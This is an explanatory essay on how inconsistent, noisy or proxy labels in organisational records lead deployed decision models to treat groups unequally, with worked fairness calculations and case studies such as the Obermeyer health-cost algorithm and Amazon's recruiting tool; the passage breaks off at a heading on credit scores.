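# How inconsistent organisational data leads to bias and discrimination in deployed AI systems

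## How organisational records reach a model's decisions

Employers, lenders, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whom to hire, which loans to approve, which patients need more care and which benefit claims to review. Many of these systems use organisational data, the records an organisation produces in its ordinary work, such as personnel files, case notes, claims and payments. Organisations first created most of these records for other purposes. A payroll clerk records an absence to calculate wages correctly, and a hospital codes a diagnosis so that an insurer pays. It rarely matters for these purposes if two offices record the same thing in slightly different ways, because the people who use the records know the local habits, but a model has only the entries. If the differences between offices correlate with sex, race, age or income, the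 model's decisions can treat groups unequally. The cause is hard to find because each record looks normal on its own.

Organisations turn to these records because collecting new data is expensive. The records already exist, usually in digital form and often going back years, and they contain outcomes, such as who stayed in the job, who repaid a loan and who came back to hospital. Developers reuse other kinds of existing data too. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. Those in the United States had mostly started from sources such as satellite data, sensor data and public datasets. Many of the 53 had used data collected for purposes unrelated to AI, such as migration surveys, and had found too little in it for a model to work with.

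### Two routes from record to decision

A retail chain with forty stores could train a model on the files of past staff to help choose which shop assistants to promote to supervisor. Each file supplies features, which are recorded facts about a person that the model uses as input, such as length of service, number of late arrivals and last appraisal grade. Each file also supplies a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which might be whether the store manager marked the assistant "ready for promotion". Training searches for the combination of features that best predicts the label across the past files. For a new candidate, the trained model produces a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the positive label is. Management, rather than the data, determines the threshold, say 0.6, above which the chain shortlists a candidate.

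The label is questionable from the start, because the chain wants to know whether someone would make a good supervisor and no column in the personnel system records that. The manager's mark is a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one the organisation cares about. *Data quality and artificial intelligence* (2019), from the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), uses nearly the same example when it asks how to measure a "good employee" and whether rarely coming late is an adequate measure. In its credit example, a lender that judges creditworthiness by income has to ask how accurate its income figures are and, separately, whether income is a good indicator of creditworthiness.

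Organisational records can affect a model's decisions in two ways, as training data and as input the model reads when making a decision. FRA distinguishes this new, unseen input from the training data. The chain might never train a model, and instead give an assistant's file to a general-purpose language model and ask for a recommendation. Its records would then affect the decision only as input.

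The difference between the routes matters for diagnosis because inconsistent labels in the chain's files cause harm in training, while inconsistent features can cause harm both in training and at each decision. A model trained on all forty stores has some chance of adjusting to each store's recording habits if the store is one of its features. A language model given a single file with the entry "late arrivals: 7" cannot tell what that store counts as late unless someone includes an explanation.

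### What makes data inconsistent

Inconsistent data are records in which the same fact is defined, judged, coded or kept differently across people, units, systems or years. Suppose a retail chain's northern stores log a late arrival after five minutes and its southern stores after twenty. A shop assistant who arrives ten minutes late every Monday would have a long list of late arrivals in the north and none in the south, even though both stores applied their own standard correctly.

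That last point separates inconsistent data from inaccurate data. A record is inaccurate when it departs from the truth, as when a clerk types 2012 for a start date of 2021. Data can be inaccurate but consistent. If every time clock in the chain ran five minutes fast, for example, all the attendance records would be wrong in the same way. Data are unrepresentative when they cover different people from those the model will judge. The chain would have this problem if it trained a model only on full-time staff, because an outside contractor kept the part-timers' files, and then used the model to score part-timers as well. Data are historically biased when they accurately record unfair treatment. If managers passed over women for years and the personnel office logged every decision correctly, the files would be accurate, consistent and complete, and a model trained on them would learn to pass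 over women.

FRA sorts data faults as survey researchers do, into errors of representation (the data do not cover the right people) and errors of measurement (the data do not capture what they should). Inconsistency is a measurement error, but an unusual one, because there is often no true value to check a record against. One manager may rate as "good" the same performance that another rates as "excellent", and a reviewer can find this fault only by comparing managers.

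Plenty of inconsistency is harmless. If half the stores write the day before the month and the other half the month before the day, a short conversion rule repairs the dates, so long as somebody knows which store does which. Even the two standards of lateness would do little unequal harm if every store employed the same mix of women and men, young and old; the model would simply get a muddier feature. Consistency, for its part, is no guarantee of fairness. Let every store deduct one point for every unplanned absence, by the same rule and with no errors. Assistants who must leave when a child falls ill will lose more points than the rest, and if most of them are women, so will women. (Whether a court would call this discrimination depends on legal tests that have little to do with data quality as such.)

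The effect of inconsistent records on a model's decisions depends on whom the errors affect. Recording error mostly reduces accuracy when it affects everyone evenly, but it can also make decisions less fair when it is group-dependent, meaning that its rate or direction differs between groups.

Errors in promotion records can bias a model when they affect one group more than another. If a company has 100 men and 100 women, 50 of each ready for promotion, and managers overlook 10% of the ready employees regardless of sex, the files will record 45 ready men and 45 ready women. A model trained on these files will make more mistakes because its examples are poorer, but the errors don't lead it to rank women below men. If managers instead overlook 10% of the ready men and 30% of the ready women, the files will record 45 ready men and 35 ready women. The model then learns a difference in readiness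 that does not exist. It can do so even if sex is not one of its features, because part-time hours, career breaks and other details in the files correlate with sex.

Random errors in records can distort the figures for one group more than another, even when the error rate is the same for both. Suppose one label in ten, chosen at random within each group, is wrong. If 50 of 100 people in a group are ready, the records still show 50, because 5 people are wrongly added and 5 wrongly removed. If 20 of 100 are ready, the records show 26, because 8 are wrongly added and 2 wrongly removed.

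### Measuring unequal treatment

Analysts check whether a model treats groups unequally by counting its decisions and mistakes for each group. Suppose the chain scores 100 assistants from group A and 100 from group B, and that 50 in group A and 20 in group B are actually suited to the job. Those shares, 0.50 and 0.20, are the groups' base rates. The model's decisions are as follows.

| | Group A, shortlisted | Group A, not shortlisted | Group B, shortlisted | Group B, not shortlisted |
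|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly suited | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Not suited | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

Suitable people on the shortlist are true positives (TP), and suitable people left off it are false negatives (FN). Unsuitable people on the shortlist are false positives (FP), and unsuitable people left off it are true negatives (TN). Five measures can be calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
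|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | 50/100 = 0.50 | 32/100 = 0.32 |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate | 0.50/0.50 = 1.00 | 0.32/0.50 = 0.64 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10/50 = 0.20 | 16/80 = 0.20 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40/50 = 0.80 | 16/32 = 0.50 |

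Calibration concerns the scores behind the decisions. A model is calibrated for a group if, among the members who receive a score s, the share who are truly positive is s, or P(truly positive | score = s, group = g) = s. Suppose the model gives everyone it shortlists a score of 0.8 and everyone else 0.2. In group A, 40 of the 50 people who score 0.8 are suited (0.80), as are 10 of the 50 who score 0.2 (0.20), so the model is calibrated for this group. In group B, only 16 of the 32 people who score 0.8 are suited (0.50), as are 4 of the 68 who score 0.2 (about 0.06), so the model overrates this group at both scores.

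In the United States, the usual benchmark for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) uses the same fraction. The chain's model, at 0.64, falls below that threshold. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, whose official standing is now in doubt, though this does not affect how the ratio is calculated. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The federal personnel office then removed its own references to them, effective July 31. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes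 Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, that change has limited practical effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that no final rule had yet appeared.

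Whether the chain's model is fair depends on the measure. Its true and false positive rates are the same for both groups, so group membership doesn't change a suited person's chance of being shortlisted, or an unsuited person's. By impact ratio and precision, the two groups fare quite differently. A better model would not remove the disagreement between measures, because even a flawless one would shortlist 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.40.

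The root of the conflict is the difference in base rates. Write b for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Then

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

If both groups have the same TPR (above zero) and the same FPR, precision can vary only with b, and it must differ whenever b does, unless the model makes no false positives. The chain could instead equalise precision by giving up equal false positive rates. Suppose the model shortlisted 16 suited and 4 unsuited people from group B. Precision would rise to 0.80 and match group A, and the true positive rates would still match. But the false positive rate in group B would be 4 in 80, or 0.05, against 0.20 in group A, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.64 to 0.40. If the chain instead insisted on shortlisting 50 people from each group, precision in group B could not exceed 0.40,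 since only 20 people in that group are suited. An organisation has to decide which equality it cares about, and a claim that a model "passed a fairness test" means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

Selection rates and impact ratios require only the decisions and people's group membership, though many organisations record group membership badly or not at all. Every other measure above also requires evidence of who is truly suited, and the only evidence available is the labels, which come from the same records.

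Suppose that the labels for group A are right, and that group B also has 50 suited people, but managers marked only 20 of them as suited. The model shortlists one in five of the people in group B with a negative label. If that rate also holds for the 30 overlooked people, 6 of them are shortlisted, and the true positive rate in group B is really 22 out of 50, or 0.44. The chain would compute 0.80 from its files and conclude that suited people in both groups have equal chances. It would also conclude that the low impact ratio merely reflects different base rates, when the managers' marking produced that difference.

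### Why organisations neglect the records

Organisations often build AI systems on misleading records without first putting them in order, and the best-known account of why comes from interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues at Google. Between May and July 2020, the team interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries who were building AI for health, farming, credit and other fields where errors hurt people. The team used the term "data cascade" for a series of compounding harms that begins with a data problem and surfaces later, sometimes after two or three years. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

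The explanation is largely about rewards. Practitioners told the team that work on models brings publications, jobs and prestige, while work on data is slow, hard to track and something clients dislike paying for. Their university courses had used clean practice data. The people who entered the data had even less reason to take care. A start-up founder in India described a community health worker who had stopped bothering because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the records. Poor documentation between organisations caused cascades for 20.8% of interviewees. In one case, collaborators changed the structure of a medical robotics data set without understanding its context, and the project lost four months of data.

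Sambasivan and colleagues also observed that practitioners judged their data by the performance of the finished model. This check is close to useless for inconsistent labels, because a performance score measures how well the model reproduces the labels. A model can therefore score well by reproducing labels that were assigned under different standards.

In one interview, a practitioner in credit assessment in India described using insurers' past decisions to accept or deny claims as labels, and estimated that 10 to 15% of those decisions were wrong. Two people could look at the same claim and disagree, and nobody could go back through the old files to correct the errors. Whether such errors would disadvantage any group depends on how the insurers distributed claims among their staff and whether the staff judged some claimants more strictly than others.

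The 92% figure is not a rate for employers or banks today. It is based on what people recalled in interviews, and the team recruited partly through personal contacts. Also, 74% of the interviewees had collected data from scratch rather than reusing existing records such as a payroll system. The account of incentives is more applicable to employers and banks than the figure is.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine learning products, with recruitment from November 2024. To address data quality, 66% said they fill in missing values and 50% said they verify data for accuracy and reliability. The most common problems were missing critical values (43%) and lack of documentation (41%), followed by privacy issues (37%), incorrect values (33%)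 and data bias (30%). The most common reason for fixing such problems, named by 68%, was their effect on model performance. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports similar priorities from 26 interviews across 23 countries, in which practitioners recognised fairness as a concern but frequently ranked it below performance, deadlines and missing features.

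In the survey, respondents who worked to ensure fair representation of groups were also more likely to report biased data as an unsolved problem (a correlation of about 0.58). Wang and colleagues are right to warn against concluding that these efforts fail, since teams are likely to adopt them where bias is already visible. The sample is also skewed, because the survey spread through professional contacts and 29.5% of respondents worked in organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

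The survey's questions about practices and problems followed nine dimensions of data quality. Consistency was not among them, because Wang and colleagues treated it as closely tied to accuracy, though FRA had listed the two separately. Merging them is understandable, but it hides the inconsistency between the northern and southern stores, where checking each attendance record against the store's own rule would find nothing wrong.

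## Outcome records that apply different standards to different people

The retail chain's two definitions of lateness distort a feature. Different standards do more damage in a label, because the label defines what counts as a correct prediction. Training fits the model to the recorded outcome rather than the event itself. If a manager has to notice something, judge it and write it down before it becomes a label, the model can at best predict whether a manager would have written it down. That depends on both what the employee did and the manager's standard, and the model learns the two together.

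### From conduct to recorded rate

Suppose the chain wants to predict which shop assistants will break its cash-handling rules next year, and uses past disciplinary entries as labels. In a given group of assistants, let p be the true rate, meaning the share who really break the rules. Let m be the share of those cases that managers miss or let pass, and f the share of rule-abiding assistants who get a false entry. Then

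recorded rate = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

The first term counts real breaches that somebody wrote down, and the second counts false entries.

Suppose 10% of older assistants and 10% of younger assistants break the rules. Managers settle matters with older assistants informally, so half of that group's breaches go unrecorded (m = 0.5), and no older assistant is wrongly recorded as breaking the rules (f = 0). Managers watch younger assistants closely and miss only 10% of breaches (m = 0.1), but they also wrongly record a breach for 2% of the younger assistants who kept the rules (f = 0.02).

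| Per 1,000 assistants | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rules | 100 | 100 |
| Breaches recorded | 50 | 90 |
| False entries | 0 | 18 |
| Recorded rate | 5.0% | 10.8% |

The records now make one group look more than twice as risky as the other, although their conduct was the same. Most of the difference comes from the missed cases. If the chain investigated every entry and removed the 18 false ones, all the remaining entries would be true, but the younger group's recorded rate would still be 9%, compared with 5% for the other group.

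The same formula works for individuals if m and f are constant within each group. A model that has learned the records perfectly would predict a 20% chance of a breach for an older assistant whose real chance is 40%, and a 37.2% chance for a younger assistant with the same real chance. If the chain refuses promotion to anyone with a predicted chance above 30%, it will refuse older assistants only when their real chance is above 60%, but younger ones when theirs is above about 32%. As with sex in the promotion files, leaving age out of the features would not prevent this.

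### Noise, uneven standards and proxy labels

People often call all of this "bad labels", but the formula shows why the kind of fault matters. When recorders merely disagree at random, m and f are the same for every group, and the formula rearranges to

recorded rate = f + (1 − m − f)p.

As long as m and f add up to less than 1, a higher true rate produces a higher recorded rate. Labelling errors of this kind, which researchers call label noise, shrink differences by the factor 1 − m − f. This is why one wrong label in ten turned true rates of 50% and 20% into recorded rates of 50% and 26% in the earlier example. Scores move closer together and the model needs more examples, but two people with the same real risk still get the same score.

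When standards differ between groups, m or f differs too, and people with the same real risk get different scores. This group-dependent error in labels is called label bias. More data of the same kind will not help, because the model then estimates the wrong rate more precisely. Label bias can also arise without prejudice. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast-density classification from mammograms, gives the example of a less experienced radiologist at a centre that mainly serves one population. The radiologist's mistakes fall mostly on that population, even if they are random from one scan to the next.

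A proxy label can cause the same problem even when the records are accurate. If a hospital uses high cost as a proxy for high need, m becomes the share of high-need patients whose costs are low, and f the share of other patients whose costs are high. Those shares can differ by race or income even if the hospital recorded every payment correctly under the same accounting rule. Training recorders to follow a common standard would help where standards differ, but it would not fix the proxy, because these recorders already follow one correctly.

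Recent work supports distinguishing noise from bias. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as generic disagreement between the recorded label and the intended one, and bias as systematic error tied to a group, annotator, tool or protocol. The paper cites earlier experiments as evidence that models are robust to noise but sensitive to bias, even at modest scales. The paper itself studies segmentation, the task of outlining an object such as a skin lesion in an image, where annotators may draw looser outlines on some skin tones than on others.

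*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measured how biased labels affect classification by flipping a growing percentage of the disadvantaged group's training labels. The group's true positive rate changed markedly, and the flipped labels harmed fairness considerably more than having too few of the group's members in the data. With 20% of the labels flipped, the gap in true positive rates was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of the training data altogether. Organisations that find a model serves a group badly may therefore not make it fairer by collecting more records about that group from the same source.

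The flips were artificial, of course, and the experiment does not establish how often real files contain errors on that scale.

### Why a test against the same labels finds nothing

Developers usually hold back some of the records, train the model on the rest and compare its predictions with the held-back labels. In the cash-handling example, a well-trained model predicts an average risk of 5% for older assistants and 10.8% for younger ones, which matches the breach rates in the held-back records. The model is therefore calibrated for both groups, but only because the same managers wrote both the training records and the held-back ones.

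For each group, the files contain only the recorded rate, but the formula has three unknowns. A recorded rate of 5% fits equally well with 10% of the group breaking the rules and managers missing half of them, or with 5% breaking the rules and managers catching them all. Further analysis of the same labels cannot show which is true. The chain needs other evidence, such as a till audit that covers every assistant alike, or a sample of incidents that fresh reviewers judge without knowing who was involved.

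The test can even lead a team to reject an accurate model in favour of an inaccurate one. If a rival model predicted the true figure, 10%, for both groups, it would seem, when checked against the held-back labels, to overstate older assistants' risk by a factor of two and slightly understate younger assistants' risk.

Parikh and colleagues offer a partial solution, an audit that requires no clean set of labels. It finds cases where a model's confident prediction contradicts the label, then compares how often this happens in each group and in which direction. They call the results proxy estimates because systematic errors in the model could produce the same pattern. For one collection of skin-lesion images, with a single outline per image, they concede that they cannot attribute the disparities uniquely to label error. The audit can also miss bias in personnel files. If managers apply an uneven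 standard to every case and the features reveal group membership, the model learns that standard, and its confident predictions agree with the biased labels.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented proxy label comes from American health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in *Science* of an algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme of extra nursing and appointments for people with complex conditions. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while those between the 55th and 96th percentiles were flagged for possible enrolment, depending on the doctor's view.

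The algorithm predicted future health-care cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that designers like this label because it summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning. These points are true, but cost data requires no cleaning only because it accurately records what was spent on care.

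The researchers had claims data and clinical records from one large health system, so they could check the risk scores against something other than the label. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?* reports that they compared the health of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at each level of score, using the number of chronic illnesses and a range of laboratory and other clinical measurements. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

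The algorithm did well by the standard of its own label, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients typically received less care than equally ill white patients, so a Black patient with $5,000 of costs was on average sicker than a white patient with the same costs. Scientific American reports several explanations from the researchers, including lower incomes, practical obstacles to getting to a clinic, doctors' bias and patients' resulting distrust. Leaving race out of the features did not prevent the problem, because the algorithm still predicted the cost difference accurately without using race or income.

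Of the patients whom the algorithm selected automatically, 17.7% were Black. The researchers calculated that without the bias the figure would have been 46.5%. Both figures are shares of the selected patients, not a Black patient's chance of being selected. The higher figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until patients at the threshold were equally healthy in both groups. They used the number of chronic illnesses as the measure of need.

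Changing the label greatly reduced the bias. The researchers tried several alternatives and measured how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score under each. A version that took predicted chronic illness into account reduced that difference by 84% according to NIHCM, while Chicago Booth gives 86% for a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a Brookings article by members of the research group, reports that adjusting the target almost doubled the number of Black patients selected, well short of the 2.6-fold rise in the simulation. The algorithm's manufacturer, whom the study did not name, confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, so it was not limited to one hospital system.

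One objection to the study is that recorded illness is also a proxy, since doctors can only diagnose patients who turn up. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations checking their own systems, accepts this and recommends comparing several measures of health. The weakness probably makes the study understate the gap, because if Black patients face more obstacles to diagnosis, the records undercount their illnesses. Another objection is that health systems run these programmes partly to save money, so cost may be exactly what they want to predict. The researchers thought the choice of cost reasonable on some level, given how strongly it correlates with need. But a health system that defends the choice this way has to say openly that it offers the extra care to people who will be expensive, rather than to people who are ill.

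The playbook turns the study's method into a graph that any organisation can draw. Analysts rank people by the algorithm's score on the horizontal axis and plot the average of the outcome the organisation actually cares about on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. If the lines separate, people with the same score have different average needs depending on their group. Obermeyer and colleagues list other labels that carry the same risk. For example, a clinic that predicts missed appointments from past ones counts patients who had no transport together with patients who chose not to come.

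Researchers examined the Emergency Severity Index at one academic medical centre. The index ranks emergency patients using a nurse's judgement and the resources each patient will probably use. Emergency doctors and nurses listed critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the researchers defined these using diagnoses and test results in the hospital's records. The index identified these conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

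The playbook says that choosing the wrong label is the most common cause of bias its writers have seen. They base this on the organisations that worked with them, so it is not an estimate of how common the problem is everywhere. The playbook also says that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others, and *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) makes the same claim. This second claim is better supported because it follows from how developers test models.

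### Ratings of potential

A similar problem affects the ratings that managers give for "potential", a forecast of how well someone would do in a bigger job. The economists Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue compared these forecasts with later performance, using data on 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *“Potential” and the gender promotion gap* (2021), women received higher ratings than men for performance but substantially lower ones for potential, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for 30 to 50% of the gap in promotions. *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025) shows that women made up just over half of the lowest-paid tenth of managers and less than a third of the best-paid tenth.

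A difference in ratings could reflect a double standard, or managers may have seen something in the men that current performance did not capture. If the second explanation were right, men and women with the same potential rating should have gone on to perform equally well. Instead, the women outperformed the men, both on average and at the margin of promotion. The comparison at the margin matters because a group with more outstanding people will have a higher average even under a common standard. The performance of people who only just won promotion indicates the standard applied to them, and the women in this position did better than the men, so managers had held women to a higher standard.

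Even when women outperformed their predicted potential, their next potential ratings stayed low. Training a model on more years of these ratings therefore doesn't remove the bias, because the later ratings apply the same standard.

Ratings of potential can influence a personnel model in more than one way. If the label is "high potential", the model learns directly to mark women down. If the label is promotion, deleting the potential column from the features won't remove the ratings' influence, because managers' views of potential helped to decide who got promoted. Later performance would make a better label, but performance in the higher job is recorded only for people who were promoted, and the performance rating is also somebody's judgement. The study understates the double standard if managers underrate women's performance too, and overstates it if they overrate women's performance.

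### When disagreement averages out

Individual managers are erratic, but this may matter less when a model learns from thousands of decisions by many managers. If the chain assigns files to managers at random, and their errors scatter evenly around the right answer, the model's prediction for a given kind of file approaches the average verdict. That average should be better than most single verdicts, so the model would treat people more consistently than the managers who supplied its labels.

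The argument works when disagreement is random, meaning that m and f are equal across groups. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) make it precise for items labelled by many annotators in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. As the number of annotators grows, the difference between groups in the majority's labels converges exponentially fast to the true difference, provided that enough reliable annotators compensate for the poor ones.

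The share of reliable annotators needed can be large. Annotators are reliable here if they are right with probability at least 1/2 + ε for every kind of item and in both groups. In the worst case, where everyone else is always wrong, reliable annotators must make up more than 1/(1 + 2ε) of the crowd. That is more than two-thirds if they are right 75% of the time, and more than five-sixths if they are right 60% of the time.

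If decision-makers share a bias, pooling their decisions can amplify it. Suppose a group of equally suited assistants have files that differ only in details that reveal their sex. Each manager marks 60% of the men and 40% of the women as ready for promotion. A majority vote of eleven such managers, judging independently, marks about 75% of the men and 25% of the women. A model trained on all the managers' individual decisions learns scores of 0.6 for the men and 0.4 for the women. With a threshold of 0.5, it selects all of the men and none of the women. Singer and colleagues describe majority voting in small crowds as an accumulator of bias when annotators share one.

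Organisations usually have only one verdict on each file, and the person who gave it may see an unusual set of cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for such records. The paper studies a child-maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The models already in use predicted whether a child would later be removed from home. Removal is a proxy label for risk, and it leaves out children whom a less drastic intervention could protect.

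The method first trains a model to predict the call workers' decisions, then selects the cases where the prediction is nearly certain, for instance where the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. A prediction might be that certain only because one worker takes all the calls of a particular kind, perhaps on the night shift. The next step therefore estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions were given slightly more weight, and excludes cases where the prediction depends heavily on a few workers. For the cases that remain, the workers' decision becomes the label. All other cases keep the recorded outcome as their label.

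De-Arteaga and colleagues found high-risk cases that the call workers recognised but the removal label did not capture, and their method significantly improved precision for those cases. This is good evidence that human decisions can correct a faulty proxy. The method requires experts to agree only on some identifiable set of cases, which matters because research suggests they seldom agree in general.

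The method improves the labels if, in cases where experts agree, their decisions match what the organisation cares about more often than the recorded outcomes do. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this from the decisions alone, because a shared belief leaves the same records whether it is correct or mistaken. They also work out which shared biases would enter the labels. If workers decide against one group 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the method does not adopt those decisions as labels, because neither figure is near 95%. If workers decide against one group almost every time because of prejudice, the method adopts their decisions as if they reflected expertise. They suggest comparing the resulting model's selection rates between groups to look for signs of bias, though a difference would not prove bias and equal rates would not rule it out.

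So the argument for averaging holds when the deciders' errors are independent, many deciders see each group's cases, and the deciders have no shared bias. An organisation can check how it distributed the cases, since the files normally record who handled each one. It cannot rule out a shared bias in the same way.

### Consistent decisions that are still unfair

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is hard to classify for this reason. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), relaying what sources told Reuters, reports that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to score applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 it was clear that the scores for software developer and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models had learned from patterns in CVs the company received over ten years, most of them from men. Goodman's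 *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a comment for the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges.

The reports don't establish whether Amazon's recruiters had held women to a higher standard and the tool copied them. The recruiters could have applied one standard to everybody, year after year, and preferred people who resembled the company's existing engineers. Their records would then contain no inconsistency, but the standard would still put women at a disadvantage.

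A third possible explanation does not require any faulty judgement by recruiters. Goodman argues that a tool which looks for CVs resembling those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. This is true of a tool that scores resemblance, because the word "women's" is unusual in a set of mostly male CVs, but not of a tool that learns to separate successful applicants from unsuccessful ones. If the second kind of tool were trained on records of equally qualified men and women who had succeeded at the same rate, the word would not help it predict success, however few women had applied. The explanation therefore depends on what the label in the training data was, which the news reports do not describe.

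The tool may not have copied anyone's standard accurately, either. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that the technology was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. A review of the old hiring files might have exposed recruiters who judged men and women differently. But to test a standard that recruiters applied evenly to everyone, Amazon would have needed evidence about the job, such as how well the women and men it hired on similar ratings later performed.

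## Input records that describe some people less accurately

Even with a sound label, a model can treat groups unequally if its features describe one group less accurately than another. Even errors that average out to zero in each group can change who gets a promotion or a loan, because a model that predicts well gives less weight to unreliable information.

### How noise changes who passes

Suppose the retail chain combines each assistant's appraisal grades into a single score, and some managers grade more strictly than others. Full-time assistants work under several managers and collect many grades, so strict and lenient grades largely cancel out. Part-time assistants may have only one or two grades, so a single strict or lenient manager can change their score a lot. Part-timers' scores are too high as often as they are too low, but the errors are larger than for full-timers. If most part-timers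 are women, the chain has noisier records for women than for men.

The score is a signal, meaning a measurement that equals the person's true quality plus an error. It isn't the best estimate of that quality. Very high signals tend to include a lucky error and very low ones an unlucky error, so a sensible predictor moves its estimate towards the group's average:

estimate = mean + r(signal − mean), where r = true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

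Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. True variance describes how much people really differ, and noise variance describes how widely the errors scatter. Without errors, r is 1 and the estimate equals the signal. If the signal is almost all noise, r is close to 0 and everybody gets nearly the same estimate. (The formula is exact when quality and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.)

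Suppose full-timers and part-timers are equally good, with true quality in each group having a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50. The errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 25 for full-timers and 55 for part-timers. The share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, r, is then 2,500/3,125 = 0.80 for full-timers and 2,500/5,525 = 0.45 for part-timers. With a score of 700, a full-timer gets an estimated true quality of 680 and a part-timer gets 645. With a score of 500, the estimates are 520 and 555.

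The part-timers' estimates therefore cluster around 600. Their standard deviation is about 34 (50 times the square root of r), compared with 45 for full-timers. The results below assume that the chain promotes everyone whose estimate reaches a fixed bar.

| Bar | Truly at or above the bar, either group | Full-timers who pass | Part-timers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 3.7% |
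| 580 | 65.5% | 67% | 72% |

Noise lowers a group's selection rate when the bar is above the group's average and raises it when the bar is below. With the bar at 660, the impact ratio for part-timers is 0.41, far below four-fifths, although the groups are equally good and the errors favour neither. At 600, half of each group passes, and at 580, part-timers pass more often than full-timers.

The noise still harms part-timers even when their selection rate is higher. An assistant with a true quality of 600 should pass a bar of 580, and does so 84% of the time if full-time but 79% if part-time. An assistant with a true quality of 560 should fail, but passes 27% of the time if full-time and 53% if part-time. At the high bar, an assistant with a true quality of 680 has a 58% chance of promotion if full-time and a 17% chance if part-time.

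These results assume that the predictor can distinguish noisy signals from more accurate ones. The chain's model can do this without data on part-time status or sex if its features include the number of grades. Otherwise, it must apply a single r to everyone. With groups of equal size, the best single value is 0.58. The result at the high bar then reverses, with 8.1% of part-timers passing compared with 3.2% of full-timers, because large errors push more part-timers above the bar. An auditor who knows only that one group's records are noisier therefore cannot predict which group will pass less often.

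Economists call the first case statistical discrimination, meaning unequal treatment by a decision-maker who uses group differences to interpret imperfect information, without any dislike of the group. Edmund Phelps set out the idea in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain examined unequal reliability in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977) and doubted that it alone amounts to discrimination against a group. If employers pay people their estimated productivity, less reliable information lowers pay for a group's more productive members and raises it for the less productive, but the group's average pay still equals its average productivity. This argument works for wages but not for promotions or loans, which depend on a cutoff. A higher estimate doesn't help weaker candidates who remain below the cutoff, so it cannot make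 up for the losses of stronger candidates.

### Noise in credit scores

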